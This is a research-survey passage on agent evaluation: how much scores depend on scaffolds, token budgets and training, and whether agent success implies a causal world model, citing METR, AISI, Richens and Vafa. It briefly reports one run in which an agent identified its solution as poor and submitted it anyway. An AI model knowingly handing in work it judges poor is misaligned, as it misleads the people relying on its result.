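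Squaring these contributions (2.5, 2.5 and 7.5) and dividing each square by the sum of the squares gives their shares of the variation in the table. The model and the scaffold account for 9% each, and the interaction for 82%. The 9% understates how much the scaffold matters, because switching to the elaborate one raises A's score by 20 points and lowers B's by 10.

The shares also depend on which models are tested. Suppose a scaffold adds 10 points to every model's score. If two models score 50 and 60 without it, the scaffold accounts for half of the variation. If they score 20 and 80, it accounts for less than 3%, even though it still adds 10 points to each score.

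### A study that credits the model

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found that very little of an agent's result was due to the scaffold. They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as molecular simulations, follow a known procedure, while others require the agent to form and test hypotheses. In one of the latter, the agent has to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents to a limited sample and watching for colour changes.

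GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B each ran in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls in one stream of text. In structured tool calling, the model's interface extracts the name and arguments of each call.

The researchers also gave the models separate quizzes on the knowledge and reasoning that each domain requires. They assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty *b* correctly with probability

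1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>)

where *a* measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They then used the estimated abilities, along with the domain, the scope of the task and the scaffold, to predict how often agents would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

To see how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of runs as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments, and link the steps that depended on each other. In 68% of the runs, the agent gathered some evidence that it didn't use. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. The agent revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26% of the runs, and ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7%. The labels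 agreed well with those of human experts on 25 runs.

Some of the ignored evidence may not have mattered, since a run counts towards the 68% even if the agent ignored only one result, and many results in a routine simulation need no response. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on procedural tasks but in 60% on hypothesis-driven ones, so they may have been somewhat more careful when the evidence was more important. The study also didn't compare the agents with human scientists. Still, an agent that ignores evidence in 60% of investigations is unlikely to be reliable.

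In a further experiment, the researchers started agents partway through a task by replaying steps from an earlier successful run. Replaying one or two steps raised the success rate on some procedural tasks. But agents did better at identifying ions, working out molecular structures and planning chemical syntheses only when they received nearly the whole run.

Ríos-García and colleagues call this an extreme form of scaffolding and take it as evidence that better context does not fix the reasoning. But the first steps of an investigation, such as requesting a spectrum, are often obvious, so an agent gains little from being given them. A nearly complete run may leave almost nothing to work out. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about scaffolds that help with the difficult steps in between, for example by making the agent compare its hypothesis with the data.

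### How far the conclusion reaches

The 1.5% is weak evidence about scaffolds in general because these two were so similar. They ran the same loop with the same tools and differed only in how the model expressed its actions. Neither added a critic, a search through alternatives or a store of notes. The models differed much more, ranging from GPT-4o (2024) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025). As in the example with scores of 20 and 80, such a wide range makes any scaffold's share look small.

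The findings about ignored evidence come only from ReAct runs, because those contain written reasoning, so they don't show whether models ignore evidence in every scaffold. In Yang and colleagues' crystal experiments, GPT-5-mini did better when it had to check its hypothesis against its own data, which suggests that the problem doesn't have to persist in every scaffold. Memory can make an even bigger difference, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

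The study is good evidence that these three models differed greatly in scientific reasoning and that the format of tool calls made little difference. The stronger conclusion, that scaffold engineering alone cannot fix the failures, goes beyond what the researchers tested.

### When scaffolds differ more

*AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared more varied scaffolds on ten long projects, such as building a game. A simulated user told the agent which requirements it had missed. The table shows each agent's average percentage score with the researchers' own scaffold and with development kits from Anthropic and OpenAI.

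| Model | Researchers' scaffold | Claude Agent SDK | OpenAI Agents SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.3 | 45.9 | 46.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50.5 | 44.6 | 37.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 45.8 | 54.4 | 43.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | 33.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 |

By the same calculation as before, the model accounts for about 58% of the variation in this table, the scaffold for 13%, and their interaction for 29%. With only ten projects, some of the interaction must be chance, and GPT-5.2's gain of 1.3 points with OpenAI's kit means very little. But Opus 4.5 gained 20.5 points with Anthropic's kit, while Kimi K2 lost 5.9.

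Starace tested each of five models with the same three scaffolds on GAIA. On the harder questions, stronger models in the Claude family depended more on the scaffold, the opposite of what Starace had predicted. After excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The same change raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about 6 points and GPT-5.5's by about 2, but both gains could be due to chance.

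These gains may not all come from dividing the work. The ReAct agent had a web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and it had no text editor. The models also ran without their reasoning mode, so a written plan may have supplied some of the reasoning they would normally do themselves.

Scaffolds built for one model can help or hurt another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) had software build a scaffold for each of several models on security tasks, then swapped the scaffolds between models. The scaffold built for Muse-Glimmer-30B raised Gemma-4-31B's success rate by 24.5 percentage points, apparently because it contained general repair procedures that Gemma lacked. The scaffold built for Gemma raised it by 32.2 points. The Muse-Glimmer scaffold lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), a scaffold tuned with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the smaller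 Claude Haiku 4.5's score on GAIA2 from 30.0% to 35.6%.

### Commercial scaffolds against plain ones

Anthropic and OpenAI put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR tested whether these scaffolds improve results on its time-horizon tasks. It compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's own Triframe. Before each action, Triframe prompts the model for strategic advice, generates several possible actions in parallel, and uses further model calls to rate them.

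METR resampled its results to see how often one scaffold would beat the other. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant. Raising Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result, so a lack of tokens probably did not limit its performance.

Some failures suggest that the commercial scaffolds performed worse because there was no user to talk to. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its four-step plan, and submitted it anyway.

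This may be why METR found no advantage for Claude Code while Li and colleagues found a large one for Anthropic's kit with the same model. Li and colleagues' agents received feedback from a simulated user, which is closer to how people use these products. METR also did not run both models in all four scaffolds. Its preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct than in Triframe and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe, so each commercial scaffold was compared with the METR scaffold that suited the model better.

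### Similar pass rates at different costs

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 programming tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus, solved (%) | MiniMax M2.5, solved (%) | Qwen, tokens per solved task | MiniMax, tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48 | 38 | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50 | 46 | 841,201 | 843,286 |
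| OpenCode | 50 | 46 | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

The scaffolds' pass rates differed by at most 8 points, which is too little to tell them apart with 50 tasks. Their token use differed by a factor of about 40. That gap is far too large to be chance, but part of it may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's total works out to under 800 tokens per turn. This is surprisingly low for an agent that would normally resend its instructions and history to the model every turn, so Goose may be reporting only some of the tokens it uses. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting among the likely causes, although they consider the overall ratio sound.

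In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found a smaller difference in token use. They ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks, allowing 50 minutes per task. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent, which offers only a command line, and 1.3 million in Pi, which adds tools for reading, searching and editing files. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in every scaffold.

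Dan and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to the variance in whether a single run succeeded. Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of it, and differences between models 2.65%. Only 0.29% came from the choice of scaffold, and another 0.36% from how model and scaffold interacted. The remaining 65% was variation between runs. The model and scaffold shares are small because the result of a single run depends heavily on the task and on luck. Of the 3.3% that involves the model or the scaffold, the model alone accounts for about four fifths.

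GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also had little room to improve, since both solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold. Inkling, a weaker model, had scores ranging from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. A scaffold can therefore matter a good deal on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, even if it hardly changes the overall score.

Scaffolds may also affect how agents fail. In Vats and Golev's experiment, agents using OpenHands accepted a plausible but wrong solution in 14 of 100 runs, while agents using the other two scaffolds never did. But *Failure as a Process* (2026), which tested seven models with each of three scaffolds, found that misuse of information was the main cause of failure in every combination. Failures may therefore come from a weakness that the models share, with the scaffold determining how a failed run ends.

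### When extra computing looks like a better scaffold

Scaffolds with critics, subagents or repeated attempts usually use more tokens than a simple loop. Suppose an agent solves a task 40% of the time, and a new scaffold gives it four independent attempts and keeps any answer that passes a sound test. This raises its chance of success to 1 − 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 87%. A simple loop with the same test and four attempts would do just as well, so the gain isn't evidence that the scaffold is better designed.

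STRIDES is a scaffold for designing policy studies. Choosing among six ordinary designs, using a similar number of tokens, improved GPT-5.1's results about half as much as STRIDES did.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, kept the scaffold fixed to study the effect of inference compute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models in one ReAct-style scaffold that summarised long histories and let the model submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the scaffold also showed the model whether each answer was correct. The table shows the average gain from raising the token limit above what other evaluations typically allow.

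| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

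The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because it is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The HealthBench results show that extra compute does not always help, even when the typical limit is low.

Comparing scaffolds at equal token budgets is still unfair if one provides better feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, submitting further answers added 25.2 points when the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, so part of even the smaller gain came from making more guesses. The benefit would be smaller for a user who needs one answer and doesn't know which is right.

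AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This is consistent with the small gains in the table, because software evaluations often already allow many millions of tokens.

AISI found a larger effect in cybersecurity. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. If a team had introduced a new scaffold along with the larger budget, it could easily have credited the scaffold with the sevenfold increase in task length.

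A fairer comparison would plot each scaffold's success against the number of tokens used. If one scaffold does better with the same number of tokens and the same feedback, it uses tokens more effectively. If the two curves coincide but one continues further, its higher final score comes from using more tokens. The scaffold may still have contributed by making the longer run possible, for example through compaction.

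### Models trained inside scaffolds

These comparisons treat the model and the scaffold as separate, but developers increasingly train models inside scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 may have done well in Anthropic's kit partly because it had been trained with similar tools. Li and colleagues suggest that GLM-4.6 and MiniMax M2, from other companies, may also have been trained to work with that kit.

According to the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), a model trained in a single scaffold may make more formatting errors when tool calls look different, or make mistakes when the history is in a different order. It may also rely on prompts that tell it to reflect or stop, and plan poorly in a scaffold that doesn't send them. KAT-Coder's developers therefore train it in several scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, and randomly change the names and formats of tools. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes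 a similar approach with many small scaffolds.

In *Learning What vs. Learning How*, Lee, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to imitate a larger model's successful runs on tasks that require several rounds of tool calls. After training with one tool-call format, the model's success rate with a different format, JSON, fell from 33.5% to 0.1%.

Lee and colleagues designed exercises to find out whether such a model has forgotten the tasks or only how to use the scaffold. The exercises state exactly which tools to call and in what order. The model still has to make the calls correctly, but it learns very little about solving the tasks. The table shows the model's success rate in one scaffold, which uses its built-in tool-call format.

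| Training | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.6 |
| Solved tasks from other scaffolds | 8.5 |
| Exercises in this scaffold | 32.5 |
| Both | 58.8 |
| Solved tasks from this scaffold | 55.2 |

The model had learned something useful from the solved tasks in other scaffolds, but it could not apply this until it had practised with the target scaffold's format. After both kinds of training, it did about as well as a model trained on solved tasks from the target scaffold. A model can therefore score low in an unfamiliar scaffold even when it knows a good deal about the task.

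Training doesn't always tie a model to its scaffold so closely. In the same study, reinforcement learning in one scaffold didn't clearly harm performance in the others. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) combined imitation with reinforcement learning and found that a model trained in one scaffold improved by 3.3 and 4.6 points in two it had never used. Training in all three scaffolds raised its scores in those two by 9.5 and 20.3 points. In *CoTrace* (2026), by contrast, a model trained by imitation solved 24.7% of a set of software tasks in an outside scaffold, compared with 34.7% before training. The trained model solved 35.0% in the scaffold developed alongside it.

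Researchers can still measure how well a model does in different scaffolds, but they can't simply attribute its score in an unfamiliar scaffold to the model and any improvement in a familiar one to the scaffold. Some of the difference may come from habits the model learned in training. To separate these effects, an evaluator could let the model practice with the unfamiliar tools without revealing anything about the tasks, as Lee and colleagues did, and then test it again. If the gap closes, the model mainly lacked experience with the tools. If a gap remains, the familiar scaffold may be contributing to the higher score.

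## Whether success shows causal understanding

An agent may succeed because it has learned what its actions cause, or because it has picked up habits that happen to suit its tasks. Its performance doesn't show which until the tasks change. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems showing that if an agent keeps succeeding when its tasks change, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct how its environment works.

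People often cite the good regulator theorem, a result from 1970, as proof that anything that controls a system well must have a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem proves much less. It shows only that some best controller responds to each state of the system in a fixed way, which is true even of a controller that does the same thing in every state.

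### Betting on a changed world

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment of causally connected variables. Someone changes the environment, for example by fixing one variable or adding noise to another, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent must then decide well without new practice. Its regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

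If the agent has zero regret after every change of this kind, including random mixtures of changes, its decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities for all the variables that affect its reward. If the regret is at most a small δ, the decisions determine an approximate model. Its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may lack some weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions need finely balanced parameters.

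We can illustrate the proof with the earlier example of two variables, X and Y, which each equal 1 in half of cases and agree in 80% of cases. The agent bets on the value of Y without seeing it and earns 1 if it is right. We tell the agent that we will set X to 1 with probability *q*, and otherwise set Y to 0.

If X causes Y, then Y will be 1 with probability 0.8*q*, so the agent should switch from betting on 0 to betting on 1 once *q* passes 0.625. If Y causes X, or a third variable causes both, setting X doesn't affect Y, and Y will be 1 with probability 0.5*q*. That is never more than a half, so the agent never has a reason to switch. An observer who varies *q* and sees the switch at 0.625 can calculate that P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8, without seeing X or Y. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between 0.594 and 0.656, so the estimate would fall between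 0.76 and 0.84. The full proof repeats this for each variable in turn while holding the others fixed.

The conclusion is to some extent already in the assumption, since an agent that chooses well after every intervention must know something about what interventions do. But the agent only bets on one outcome, and we can still infer from its bets how hidden variables further up the causal chain affect each other. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any such change, and for any reward that depends on the same variables.

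A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the agent's decision cannot affect the variables that determine its reward. It therefore covers a doctor's diagnosis but not the treatment, and most of the agents in the earlier experiments act on their environments. Richens and Everitt expected the proof to extend to such cases. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended it in 2025 to some sequences of decisions whose effects pass through the environment.

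### Choosing between long goals

The second theorem is closer to what agents do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth *n* is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent, so an agent with δ = 0.5 succeeds at least half as often as the best one.

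Let P be the true probability that an action in a given state leads to some next state. If the agent's failure rate is at most δ on all goals up to depth *n*, an outsider can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.7 and the agent handles goals of depth 101 perfectly, the error is at most 0.065. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the limit is 0.092 at that depth and 0.009 at a depth of 10,001. So even a rather unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can pursue deep enough goals.

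The proof again uses the point where the agent switches from one choice to the other. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time. The agent must press one of two buttons, then pull the lever ten times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times, and if it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. With *r* = 6, blue is better, with a 65% chance of success. With *r* = 7, red is better, with a 62% chance. An onlooker who sees the agent switch between these two values can infer that the lever opens the door between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 pulls, the range shrinks to about one percentage point.

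The theorem doesn't apply to agents that only pursue goals one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices need not reveal anything about the probabilities, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They also tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The estimated probabilities were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

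Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two assumptions from the original theorem, that the agent sees the whole environment and that it never chooses at random. An agent that chooses randomly still has to learn how the environment works, provided that its failure rate is below a half. Cifuentes also showed that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

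The second theorem recovers only the effects of the agent's own actions, which is less than a causal graph contains. If two properties of the environment change together, it doesn't show which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent needs more causal knowledge to cope with a changed environment than to meet new goals in a familiar one. This fits the CausaLab results, where GPT-5.2 predicted well from a graph that left out arrows it didn't need for those predictions.

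### Where the model of the world might be

Both theorems treat the agent as a single function from its observations and task to an action, so neither shows which part of the agent holds the model. An agent that passes all its Blocksworld goals to a classical planner could satisfy the second theorem, but the model extracted from its choices would be the domain file an expert wrote. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) observes that current agents usually have pieces of a world model scattered across prompts, model weights, stored records, tools and control code, which makes them hard to inspect or update.

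An evaluator could find where the causal knowledge comes from by giving the bare model and the full agent the same either-or choices. If the bare model switches its choice at the right points, the knowledge is in its weights. If only the full agent does, the scaffold supplies some of it.

The lever example also shows why an agent can't pass this test by exploring, since it has to press a button before it has ever pulled the lever. In an unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 game, no agent could pass before its first move. GPT-6 Astra might pass later, when its reasoning and symbolic notes contain the rules it has found. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* studies this kind of case, in which the agent sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the environment has to be in its memory.

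Many scaffolds let an agent try things out, which reduces its need for a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can observe it instead of representing it. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to him. But a coding agent that runs the tests after every edit partly follows Brooks's advice. It can fix a bug without predicting what any of its edits would do, so its success is weaker evidence of causal knowledge than the same success without the tests.

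Benchmarks rarely meet the conditions of either theorem. They typically give each task one goal and report an average score, and they seldom tell the agent that a command now behaves differently to see whether it adjusts. The second theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false once the agent has deleted the only copy of a file. The theorems therefore generally don't show whether existing scores reflect causal understanding. A test based on them is feasible, though, because estimating one transition probability takes only *n* either-or goals.

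Even an agent that passed might not use its model to plan, because a huge table listing the right action for every goal and history would pass too. Richens and colleagues say they prove only that the policy encodes a world model and make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

### A map of Manhattan

The theorems don't establish what follows from success on a narrower range of tasks. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) trained neural networks on routes through Manhattan. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions, and the networks learned to predict the next turn. One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random wandering.

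The networks did very well by ordinary measures. Nearly all the turns they predicted were legal, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. But choosing legal moves can be very weak evidence of causal understanding. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

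They therefore tested whether a network allowed the same continuations after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. They call this measure compression, and a perfect score is 1. They also added detours by sometimes replacing the network's choice with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. The street map they reconstructed from the third network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

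Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, later looked for the map inside the networks. The table combines results from both papers. The detour column shows results with detours on 10% of turns, and the last column gives the number of intersections that Beckmann and colleagues could identify from the network's internal activity at least 90% of the time.

| Training routes | Compression score | Valid routes with detours (%) | Intersections identifiable inside the network (%) |
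|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 6 | 12.7 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 4 | 17.1 |
| Random | 0.50 | 100 | 99.6 |

The third network had an accurate map after all. In 89% of cases, Beckmann and colleagues could also recover where a legal move led. To check that the network used this map, they edited its activity to change its recorded position to a different intersection near the destination. In 200 trials, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used the activity patterns for random intersections.

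The network's mistakes came from misidentifying the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and on long rides far from the destination, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become stronger than the right one. When the researchers kept strengthening the right pattern, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The compression test was also misleading, because 94 of the 146 pairs of routes they examined failed it even though the network had placed both routes in every pair at the correct intersection.

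This reply is convincing for the third network, but it supports Vafa and colleagues on the other two. The network that found the shortest routes had hardly any map, while the one that wandered had an excellent one. Shortest routes use only some of the possible turns, so a network can learn to reproduce them without learning where the other turns lead. An agent trained only on efficient solutions may have the same weakness.

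### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has learned the law of gravity. They trained one on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions on new systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1).

Knowledge of a law should make related problems easier, so researchers trained the network further on a different task, predicting the force on a planet. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and three did not include the distance. The program found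 the right law every time when it used the answers of a learner that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The test was somewhat unfair. The network needed the planets' masses to calculate the forces, but it had little chance of inferring them from the data, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. This doesn't explain why the distance was missing, though, since the data included every planet's position.

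In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. Before training, the network represented neighbouring bins as no more alike than distant ones, and it never fully learned how the bins were arranged in space. Its representation of a circular orbit was a fuzzy cloud, which made distances hard to compute.

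Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training, so that the network learned to tolerate small errors. What it learned depended on how many past positions it was given. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it computed something like Newton's forces. Both methods predict the orbit, but only the second can also predict what would happen if the sun's mass doubled.

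The result shows that such networks can find a causal law, but not that they would find it unaided. As with many scaffolds, people supplied a useful part of the answer. In Newton's mechanics, a planet's last two positions are enough to determine the next, and Liu and colleagues built this into the design by hiding earlier positions from the network. They describe this as a simple and general assumption, which is fair, but they also knew which law they were looking for.

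All of these networks were small and trained on one kind of data. A current agent's model has been trained on text about Newton's law, and the agent can fit formulas with code, so the experiments are poor evidence about what it would do with the same orbits. They do support Yang and colleagues' conclusion from CausaLab that accurate predictions don't prove a system has found the mechanism.

### Facts, words and tests

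Some of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Success in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where models have to discover the rules by playing, is good evidence against the conjecture of Zečević and colleagues that correct causal answers come only from training data, at least where the rules are deterministic. Results on disguised planning tasks have resolved most of the doubts Kambhampati's group had about whether the best reasoning models can plan.

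Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. Zečević and colleagues hold that an answer learned from an encyclopedia isn't understanding. By that standard, much of what a medical student knows about drugs isn't understanding either. People also disagree about whether a model "plans" when it calls a solver, even though they agree on what the model and the solver each do.

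The term "world model" is also ambiguous. Researchers use it for predictive models of how an environment changes, for learned simulators, and for systems that generate observations and actions together (Zhu, 2026, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*). Yann LeCun gives a predictive world model a major role in his proposed design for autonomous machines. *Qwen-AgentWorld* cites the theorem of Richens and colleagues but still calls world modelling a crucial missing piece for general agents. These positions are compatible if the theorem is about information implicit in an agent's choices and the developers want a simulator that the agent can consult. Today's agents may also not be general enough for the theorem to apply.

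Judging by their methods, researchers seem to want different evidence of causal understanding. Richens and colleagues look for low regret across many goals or changes. Vafa and colleagues look at how a model extends what it knows to a new problem from a few examples. Beckmann and colleagues think that neither good behaviour nor an accurate internal map is enough alone, and they want to see which internal mechanisms use the map and when those mechanisms fail. This last test requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

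A behavioural test could still satisfy several of these standards at once. The agent would experiment on an invented causal system whose variables have meaningless names, so it could not recall the answer. The evaluator would then stop the experiments, announce changes to the system, and set goals the agent had not practised. Repeating this final stage without the agent's notes, and again without its tools, would show how much of its causal knowledge depends on the scaffold. CausaLab and the ACED experiments also use new causal systems, but they mostly end with one prediction or one repair.
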